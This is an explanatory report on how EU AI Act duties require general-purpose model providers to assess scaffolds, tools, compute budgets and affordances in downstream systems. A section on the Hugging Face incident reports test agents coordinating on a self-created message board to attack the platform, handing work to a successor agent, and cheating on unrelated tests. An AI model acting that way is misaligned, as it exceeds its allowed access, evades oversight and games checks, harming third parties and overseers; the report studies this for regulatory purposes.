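# How far providers of general-purpose AI models must assess the systems others build with them

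## What is a general-purpose AI model, and who builds on it?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places duties on the companies that develop such models, and heavier duties on those that develop the most capable ones. Some of the risks those companies must assess arise only after somebody else has built a product on the model.

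The American developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Anthropic offers the model in its chatbot, Claude.ai, and in Claude Code, a product for programmers in which the model edits files and runs commands in a terminal, a text window for operating a computer. On 24 July, GitHub (2026), a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software code, announced Opus 5 as an option in its own coding assistant, GitHub Copilot.

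Anthropic designs the first two products itself. It writes the model's instructions, picks its tools and decides what happens when a request looks dangerous. If Anthropic's filters flag a request as possible cyber misuse, both products pass it by default to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*. GitHub makes most of the design choices in Copilot, but Anthropic keeps a few, and Opus 5's safeguards against harmful cyber requests still operate there. In November, GitHub (2026) told customers that Anthropic's safety classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) require data retention by default for a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, though certain large customers can get an exemption.

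Developers can also use Anthropic's Opus 5 through Bedrock, a service run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Bedrock offers the model with no data retention by default, keeps customers' data on AWS infrastructure and supplies guardrails that Amazon manages (AWS, 2026). If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on Bedrock, Anthropic may have no record of what the assistant does.

A model's maker can be even further removed from the finished product when software selects the model. In October 2026 GitHub made Copilot Fusion, an option that chooses models for the user, generally available. The Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding* describes three ways it works. One model may solve the task alone. A cheap model may draft an answer, which a quality check accepts or hands to a stronger model. Or one model may draft an answer, a second criticise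 it, and the first revise it. A developer could test its model thoroughly in isolation and learn little about how it behaves when paired with another.

### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An *AI system* is a usable product or service that combines a model with other software, even if that is only a chat window. A *tool* is an outside function the model can call, such as a web browser, a code runner or a database. A *scaffold*, also called a harness, is software that prompts the model repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

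An *agent* is a model in a scaffold that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, for instance to test a piece of code. The scaffold runs the test and sends the result back as text, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. The model only writes text, but the scaffold turns that text into actions, within the permissions the builder has given it. An agent with a terminal and the right password can therefore delete a company's customer database, while a model in a chat window can only explain how to do it.

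"Agent" is not a legal term, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, considers that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Unlike a scaffold and everything else described above, it changes the model itself, that is, the numerical parameters that training produced. *Integration* means a particular way of building a model into an AI system, with its scaffold, tools and permissions, without changing those parameters.

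### The chain from developer to user

A *model provider* is a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. A *downstream provider* builds an AI system on a model, usually one that somebody else made. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system in its own work a *deployer*. AT&T, an American telecommunications company whose programmers use Copilot Fusion, is a deployer. GitHub is the downstream provider, and the developers of the underlying models are the model providers.

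Some chains also include a *downstream modifier*, which changes the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on its own documents. The modifier may then build a product on the altered model or pass it on. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier counts as a model provider itself only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

Four definitions in Article 3 of the Act set out this chain in law. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the official wording, and the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the July 2026 amendments left all four unchanged.

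- **General-purpose AI model, Article 3(63).** A model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider markets it, and can go into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Models still in research, development or prototyping before release fall outside.
- **Systemic risk, Article 3(65).** A risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".
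- **General-purpose AI system, Article 3(66).** An AI system based on a general-purpose model that can serve a variety of purposes, both in direct use and as a part of other AI systems.
- **Downstream provider, Article 3(68).** The provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether it made the model itself or obtained it from another company under contract.

The last definition is wider than everyday usage. Under it, Anthropic is both the model provider of Opus 5 and, when it sells Claude Code, a downstream provider.

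The first and second definitions matter more for how far a model provider's assessment must extend. Use in other products is part of what makes a model general-purpose, so a provider should expect other companies to build on its model, though it is much harder to know what they will build. Under the Act, a systemic risk is by definition one that can spread through the value chain, such as the line of companies from Anthropic through GitHub to AT&T. An assessment that covered only the model would leave out the route by which the harm is expected to spread.

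### Why the Act regulates models at all

The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI by use, so software that screens job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. Uuk (2026) describes how this changed in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. He has a stake in the debate because he works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that argued in the 2021 consultation that the draft did not address models that cut across its categories of use. The sequence of events, however, is a matter of record. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, raised the idea of treating general-purpose models separately. The member states agreed on some obligations in late 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. Parliament added a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators settled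 the final structure that December.

One model can underlie thousands of applications, and no single application reveals the model's risks. Rules for models addressed this problem but created another, because model providers now have duties about effects that may depend on products they do not make.

### Duties of every model provider, and extra duties for systemic risk

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the consolidated text of Article 53, which applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, including the model's evaluation results, ready for the authorities, and give information to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source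 licence and makes its parameters public is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Almost all of this is paperwork. Article 53 contains no general duty to test the model for danger. That duty comes from Article 55, which binds only providers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
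- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion and theft.

The second duty covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. Because this includes "use", the assessment must look beyond the provider's own laboratory, but Article 55 does not specify which uses or users it covers.

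The Act relies heavily on the amount of computation used in training to decide which models fall under Article 55. Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) in total.

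Engineers commonly estimate the training compute of a language model as six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^24, which is just below the threshold. Training a model with 150 billion parameters on the same data takes 1.35 × 10^25, which is above it.

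The compute threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, but it doesn't settle a model's classification. Article 52 lets the provider of a model above the threshold argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can change the threshold as technology develops. A provider can count compute before anybody has run an evaluation, but compute measures only what went into the model. Two models with identical training compute receive the same presumption even if one will only answer questions and customers will give the other control of their servers.

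### The Code of Practice

Article 55 sets out four short duties but does not define "state of the art" evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, and nearly a thousand interested parties took part. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. Its Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and directs providers to take account of how others will integrate their models.

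Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. However, Article 55 reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker. *AI Act*, by the law firm UGGC Avocats, therefore overstates the Code's effect when it describes adherence as bringing a "presumption of compliance". Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that the Code's own objectives acknowledge that following it does not by itself guarantee compliance. A signatory could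 in principle follow every measure and still have to defend its assessment before the Commission.

In early September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported xAI's decision on 31 July 2025. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign.

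The list has changed since, though not among the large developers. In April 2026 the European Commission still listed 28 full signatories. Eight small organisations then disappeared from the list and another, AI Studio Delta, joined it. Meta was still absent in September, though in July it had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

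A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Articles 53 and 55 apply to both Meta and OpenAI, and a provider that has not signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

### Enforcement

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

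ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026 and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions by November. The office has modest resources, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported a staff of 145, 38 of whom worked on AI safety.

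Who supervises an AI system also depends on who built it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office oversees model providers and the AI systems they build on their own models. National authorities oversee most other systems. The AI Office therefore oversees both Opus 5 and Claude Code, while a national authority would normally oversee a hospital software company that builds on Opus 5.

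Article 55 nevertheless places the duty to assess systemic risk on the model provider alone. Much of that risk appears only once a model has tools, permissions and a large number of users, and other companies often determine all three. Article 53 requires the model provider to give information to downstream providers, but neither article requires downstream providers to tell the model provider what they have built. Opus 5 came out in July, and GitHub opened Fusion to all its customers in October. How much of other companies' use of Opus 5 did Anthropic have to anticipate and test before releasing it?

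## How much do scaffolds and tools change what a model can do?

Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic could test it in Claude Code, in a plain chat window or in an imitation of a customer's product. If all three gave the same result, one round of testing would cover most of what customers could build. Researchers have kept the model fixed, changed the software around it and found differences in results ranging from zero to about 80 percentage points.

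### One task, with and without a scaffold

Suppose an online shop's software sometimes charges a customer twice. A programmer pastes the complaint and one file of code into a chat window and asks for a fix. The model writes one in a single pass. It has only the one file, so the fix may call a function that does not exist, and the model cannot run the code to check. If the fix fails, the programmer has to paste the error message into the chat.

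With the same model in a scaffold that has a terminal and access to all the shop's code, the work might go like this:

1. The model requests a search for every place where the software charges a card. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input.
2. The model writes a small test that imitates a dropped connection. The scaffold runs the test, which produces two charges, so the model can now trigger the bug at will.
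3. The model edits the payment code. The new test passes, but an older test, for refunds, now fails.
4. The scaffold returns the error message. The model finds that refunds use the same function, revises the edit, and all the tests pass.

The model's parameters are the same in both cases. In the chat window it had one file and one attempt, while the scaffold gave it the other files, several attempts and a result after each attempt.

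Longer jobs also need memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and an agent that works for hours will fill it. The scaffold can then drop the oldest text, keep notes, or replace the earlier text with a summary, which engineers call *compaction*. If it drops the wrong text, the model may retry an edit that failed an hour earlier.

A scaffold can also run several copies of the job in parallel and keep one that passes the tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

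1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. In practice the chance is often lower, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places. Whoever runs the model also needs a way to recognise a successful attempt, such as a reliable set of tests.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues examined ways to improve a finished model without retraining it. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, the study found that some of these techniques improved a model as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute would, and estimated that one agent scaffold was equivalent to about a tenfold increase. Scaffolds have become much more complex since then.

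### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made up of unfamiliar turn-based games, which a model must learn to play without instructions. Models score higher when they need fewer actions compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, a difference of 36 points. Both runs used maximum reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The model's best score in the Provider Adapter harness was 99.9%, at a different effort level.

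According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in how they handle memory. The Standard harness supplies all the information a model needs to solve each game, but leaves the model to select what to carry forward in visible notes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already explained why this might matter. Its engineers noticed that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's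 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

Memory mattered even more when Astra reasoned less. At low effort, it scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard result. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 in the Provider Adapter, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

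ARC Prize intends to publish both kinds of score. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. The Provider Adapter is more relevant to a provider that wants to know what its customers could do with a model, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness.

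The gap is probably not the same size on other tasks. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and a player does badly if it forgets what it has learned.

### Comparisons of scaffolds on practical tasks

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On two benchmarks, they could compare a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the task. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. It did better in 11 of 12 on a set of real software bugs.

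In December 2025, after a tip from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, the same team found that its specialised scaffold for CORE-Bench, CORE-Agent, had been holding a newer model back. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* compares it with Anthropic's commercial product:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
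| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* also lists a 33% score for Opus 4.5 with the general-purpose scaffold, so the same model scored 33%, 42% and 78% on the same tasks. The team later raised the 78% to 95% by correcting grading errors and removing an impossible task.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a study by the AI-capabilities research organisation METR, found no such advantage for commercial products. It compared the two products with METR's own general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, using the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. At each step, Triframe has the model propose several actions, then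 rates them and carries out the best.

METR randomly resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and for GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the estimate. Claude Code and Codex may have been at some disadvantage because they are meant for people who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who was not there.

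Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high in Claude Code as in CORE-Agent, but Claude Code had no advantage over METR's simple loop. The two comparisons used different tasks, which may explain some of this, and different baselines. The CORE-Bench team suspects that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered a stronger one. If so, much of the 36-point gain came from removing those instructions, and a simple loop might have achieved a good part of it.

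In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled comparison of five models, each with three scaffolds, on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three attempts at each question with each scaffold. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

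The 28-point gap for Opus is less reliable than it looks. It excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Opus did worst in the ReAct loop, which had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so the loop's design may not explain the whole difference. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off to control costs. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap is hard to distinguish from no effect, because the best and worst of three noisy scores will differ even if the scaffolds are equally good.

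Other comparisons fall in between:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a change of scaffold moved GPT-5 by up to 11 points and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.
- Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. The tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times.
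- Snorkel AI, a data company, lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT on 101 spreadsheet-modelling tasks. That is about 16 tasks against 8, a small sample for a doubling.

All of these measure ability, and the effect may be smaller on safety benchmarks. Starace cites a 2026 study by Gringras that covered six models in four deployment configurations, with 62,808 observations, and found little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

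### More computing time

A scaffold also determines how long a model may work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) isolated this factor in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one simple scaffold, ten times per task, and raised the token budget, which caps how much text the model can take in and produce. The gains below are averages across the models, measured from the highest budget that published tests normally use.

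| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (terminal tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

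The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains in software were small largely because testers already allow generous compute budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is a clearer case of compute not helping, since its usual budget is tiny and 600 times as much made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

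When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, scores rose by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without that feedback. The researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, so a customer who needs a single final answer would gain less.

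More reasoning does not always make a model more accurate. When Kapoor's team raised the reasoning effort of four models, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. But their "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, about a quarter of what McFadyen and colleagues allowed in each call.

The effect is large in cybersecurity, one of the areas where regulators most want to know what models can do. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the token budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI has said that the longest task in that suite is 12 hours. A separate AISI exercise, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20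 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### Why a low score proves little

*Elicitation* means bringing out a model's full abilities in a test. *Under-elicitation* is a result that is too low because the tester did not do this. A tester who had capped The Last Ones at 2.5 million tokens would have seen every model fail, and might have told a regulator that none could carry out such an attack, when some could.

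The reason is simple arithmetic. A tester can try only some of the ways to set up a model, so:

best score in the setups tested ≤ best score in any possible setup

Testing a model in another setup can raise its best result but can't lower it. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task in at least one setup, while a failure shows only that the setup tested was not enough. This matters for safety assessments because the reassuring result is usually a failure, so the Code requires Signatories to guard against under-elicitation.

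Some under-elicitation comes mainly from the test setup rather than from the model or the difficulty of the task. On three of their benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had run into a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark depending on which programming interface testers used to access its model. Scaffolds may also need to be adapted to particular models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used a different scaffold for OpenAI's o1 models because they seemed to struggle with tools. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others.

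A low score is still somewhat informative, and more so if the tester has tried several good scaffolds and raised the budget until the score stopped rising. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on The Last Ones levelled off early, and they think the model had reached the limit of its ability. They also warn that weak gains in their tests do not rule out larger ones with other scaffolds or tools.

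High scores need checking as well. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which agents had found the benchmark's answers online. A tester who does not read the record of the agent's actions could mistake the resulting scores for evidence of ability.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Epoch AI says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, but its figures cover only two models. If stronger models generally depend less on their scaffolds, providers could assess them more easily, because one good test would represent more of the systems customers might build.

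Starace predicted the same pattern before collecting his data, but his results did not support it. On the easier questions, the weakest model he tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, did show the largest gap, at 23 points. On the harder ones, however, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold once he excluded the faulty runs, while GPT-5.5 gained little from any scaffold. The scaffold's effect was more closely related to which company made the model than to how strong the model was. The CORE-Bench results also contradict the idea that gains shrink as models improve, because Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Claude Code, while its predecessor, Opus 4.1, lost 9.

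The evidence suggests that the gains from more computing time are growing. AISI found that newer models generally benefited more from a larger token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in its cyber estimates was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million.

Gains from a better setup disappear once a task becomes easy for the model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite, even with the 2.5-million-token cap, so a better setup could hardly have improved their results. It could still help on harder tasks outside the suite.

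Nobody has yet tracked scaffolds and models together for long enough to settle the question. Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data for 18 models and concluded that it could not show a trend over time. They did find that the same scaffold could help some models and hurt others. They suggest this might become more common because Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, which outside companies cannot do. If so, a provider's own product will often be a good place to test what its model can do. However, Opus 4.1 did better on CORE-Bench in a scaffold written by outside researchers than in Claude Code.

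## Why do tool access, autonomy and reach count as sources of risk?

Scaffolds and tools can change what a model is able to do. Its surroundings can also change how much harm it does when its ability stays the same. A rough formula shows why:

harmful incidents = tasks × share of tasks in which the model attempts harm × share of attempts that nobody stops

Suppose agents running on one model carry out 10 million tasks a month, and the model attempts something harmful in one of every 100,000, or 100 times a month. If people review the agents' actions and stop 95% of the attempts, five get through. Without reviewers, all 100 do, and with ten times as many users and still no reviewers, 1,000 do. These numbers are made up, and many real attempts would fail for other reasons, but the model is the same in all three cases. Its tools mostly affect how bad each incident is.

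According to *Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. They also depend on the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its provider releases it and whether its guardrails can be removed.

The same factors help decide which models fall under Article 55. The designation criteria in the European Commission's *Recital 111* include a model's number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can access. Under an annex to the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The European Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models that agents are built on.

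### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides the sources of systemic risk into three open-ended lists. The first has 14 *capabilities*, things a model can do, such as planning over a long period. The second has 10 *propensities*, things it tends to do, such as making up facts or resisting changes to its goals. The third has 13 "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". An *affordance* is what a model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do.

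One activity can appear in more than one list. The ability to use tools is a capability, but access to them is an affordance. A tendency to collude with other AI systems is a propensity, while contact with those systems belongs in the third list. To break into a company's network, an agent usually needs the skill, some tendency to try and a connection.

The Code does not define "affordance", and it does not separate the affordances in the third list from the "other" sources. The 13 items fall fairly naturally into six groups, though the Code itself neither groups them nor assigns control over them to anybody:

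| Group | Items in Appendix 1.3.3 | Who mostly controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and compute | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability | The builder of the AI system, within limits that the model provider sets |
| Human oversight | Level of human oversight; lack of explainability or transparency | The builder and deployer control oversight; the model provider has more influence on explainability |
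| Users | Number of business users and end-users; inappropriate use | Shared: the model provider can restrict access, but customers find the end-users |
| Release and protection | Release and distribution strategy; vulnerability to removal of guardrails; vulnerability to theft or leaks; weak infrastructure security | The model provider |
| Other AI systems | Interactions with other AI models and systems | The builder of the AI system |
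| Surroundings | Balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the people or environment affected | Largely outside the chain's control |

The model provider firmly controls only four of the 13 items, but one of those, the release strategy, affects its influence over many of the others. A provider that offers its model only through its own service can limit the computing power a customer uses, or cut the customer off. If a provider publishes the parameters instead, anyone with the hardware can run the model with any tools and no supervision, and the provider can't undo the release.

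### The origin of the idea in AI auditing

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in 2023 by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, proposed that auditors should separately examine an AI system's affordances, or "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world". The researchers worked at Apollo Research, a London organisation that itself evaluates AI models. They worked back from a system's effects on the world to its behaviour, and from there to the capabilities, propensities and affordances on which that behaviour depends.

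To separate what a system can do now from what it could do in other circumstances, they introduced three terms:

- **Contextual capabilities** are what a system can do right now with the affordances it has. However good a model would be at browsing the web, it can't do so without an internet connection.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what the system could do after obtaining further affordances by itself. GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator.
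- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do with any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in storage on a disk still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation.

Each set contains the one before it:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

A new tool can enlarge the first two sets while the third stays the same. A developer can therefore make a system more dangerous without further training, and an audit done only when a new model comes out would miss the change. Sharkey and colleagues recommended auditing proposals to change a system's affordances, including new tools, new scaffolds, weaker guardrails and wider distribution. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* also includes affordances among the links in the causal chain on which auditors can act.

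The boundary between capability and affordance is somewhat blurry, and papers draw it in different places. Sharkey and colleagues treat a scaffolding program as an affordance, but they say that the prompts inside it shape capabilities, because a model can learn new skills from text in its prompt. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts the actions an agent can carry out with its tools, such as running code, as capabilities, and the system's components and design as affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) keeps the 2023 definition and adds that even if an agent needs a certain affordance for its task, the builder can still narrow its permissions. An agent that answers questions about a database does not need permission to delete records.

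The Code cites no source for its use of the term. Its drafters had other material to draw on, including *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue that researchers compiled to inform standards and codes under the Act. But the Code's rule that a Signatory may have to reassess a model when it gains tools closely resembles what Sharkey and colleagues recommended.

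### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that one agent had created. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* reports that about 700 joined the attack, a figure that came from METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, and that OpenAI confirmed.

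OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, so it had reason to think about what one agent could do. The message board gave the agents an affordance that OpenAI had not planned, which put more capabilities within their reach. When the agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, it passed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. At least four items in Appendix 1.3.3 are relevant: interaction with other AI systems, scalability, infrastructure security and human oversight. On oversight, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

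The incident does not show how much the setup contributed. Nobody has published a comparison with the same agents in a properly isolated environment, and the agents' propensities clearly mattered too. OpenAI reported that its agents had also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one that involved a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, told reporters that this made the behaviour more concerning.

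*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) makes clear that the attack happened while OpenAI was testing the models itself, not in a customer's product. Few customers would run tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, so the incident is poor evidence of how often something similar would happen after release. It is better evidence that a provider can misjudge affordances even in an environment it designed, and it will usually know much less about its customers' environments.

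### Unsupervised internet access under the Code

Suppose a Signatory sells a model in an agent that can open a web page only with the user's approval. The Signatory now wants to let the agent use the internet without approval. That would change both the agent's access to tools and the level of human oversight, which are two of the items listed in Appendix 1.3.3.

Under Measure 2.1, the Signatory lists possible systemic risks and analyses their sources, so both changes belong in that analysis. Every Signatory's list includes four risks whatever the analysis finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For those four, internet access matters mainly from the next step onwards, when Measure 2.2 requires the Signatory to develop "appropriate" scenarios of how each risk might materialise, without prescribing their content.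 A useful scenario for cyber offence would state what the agent can reach, who is monitoring it and how far the damage could spread before anybody noticed.

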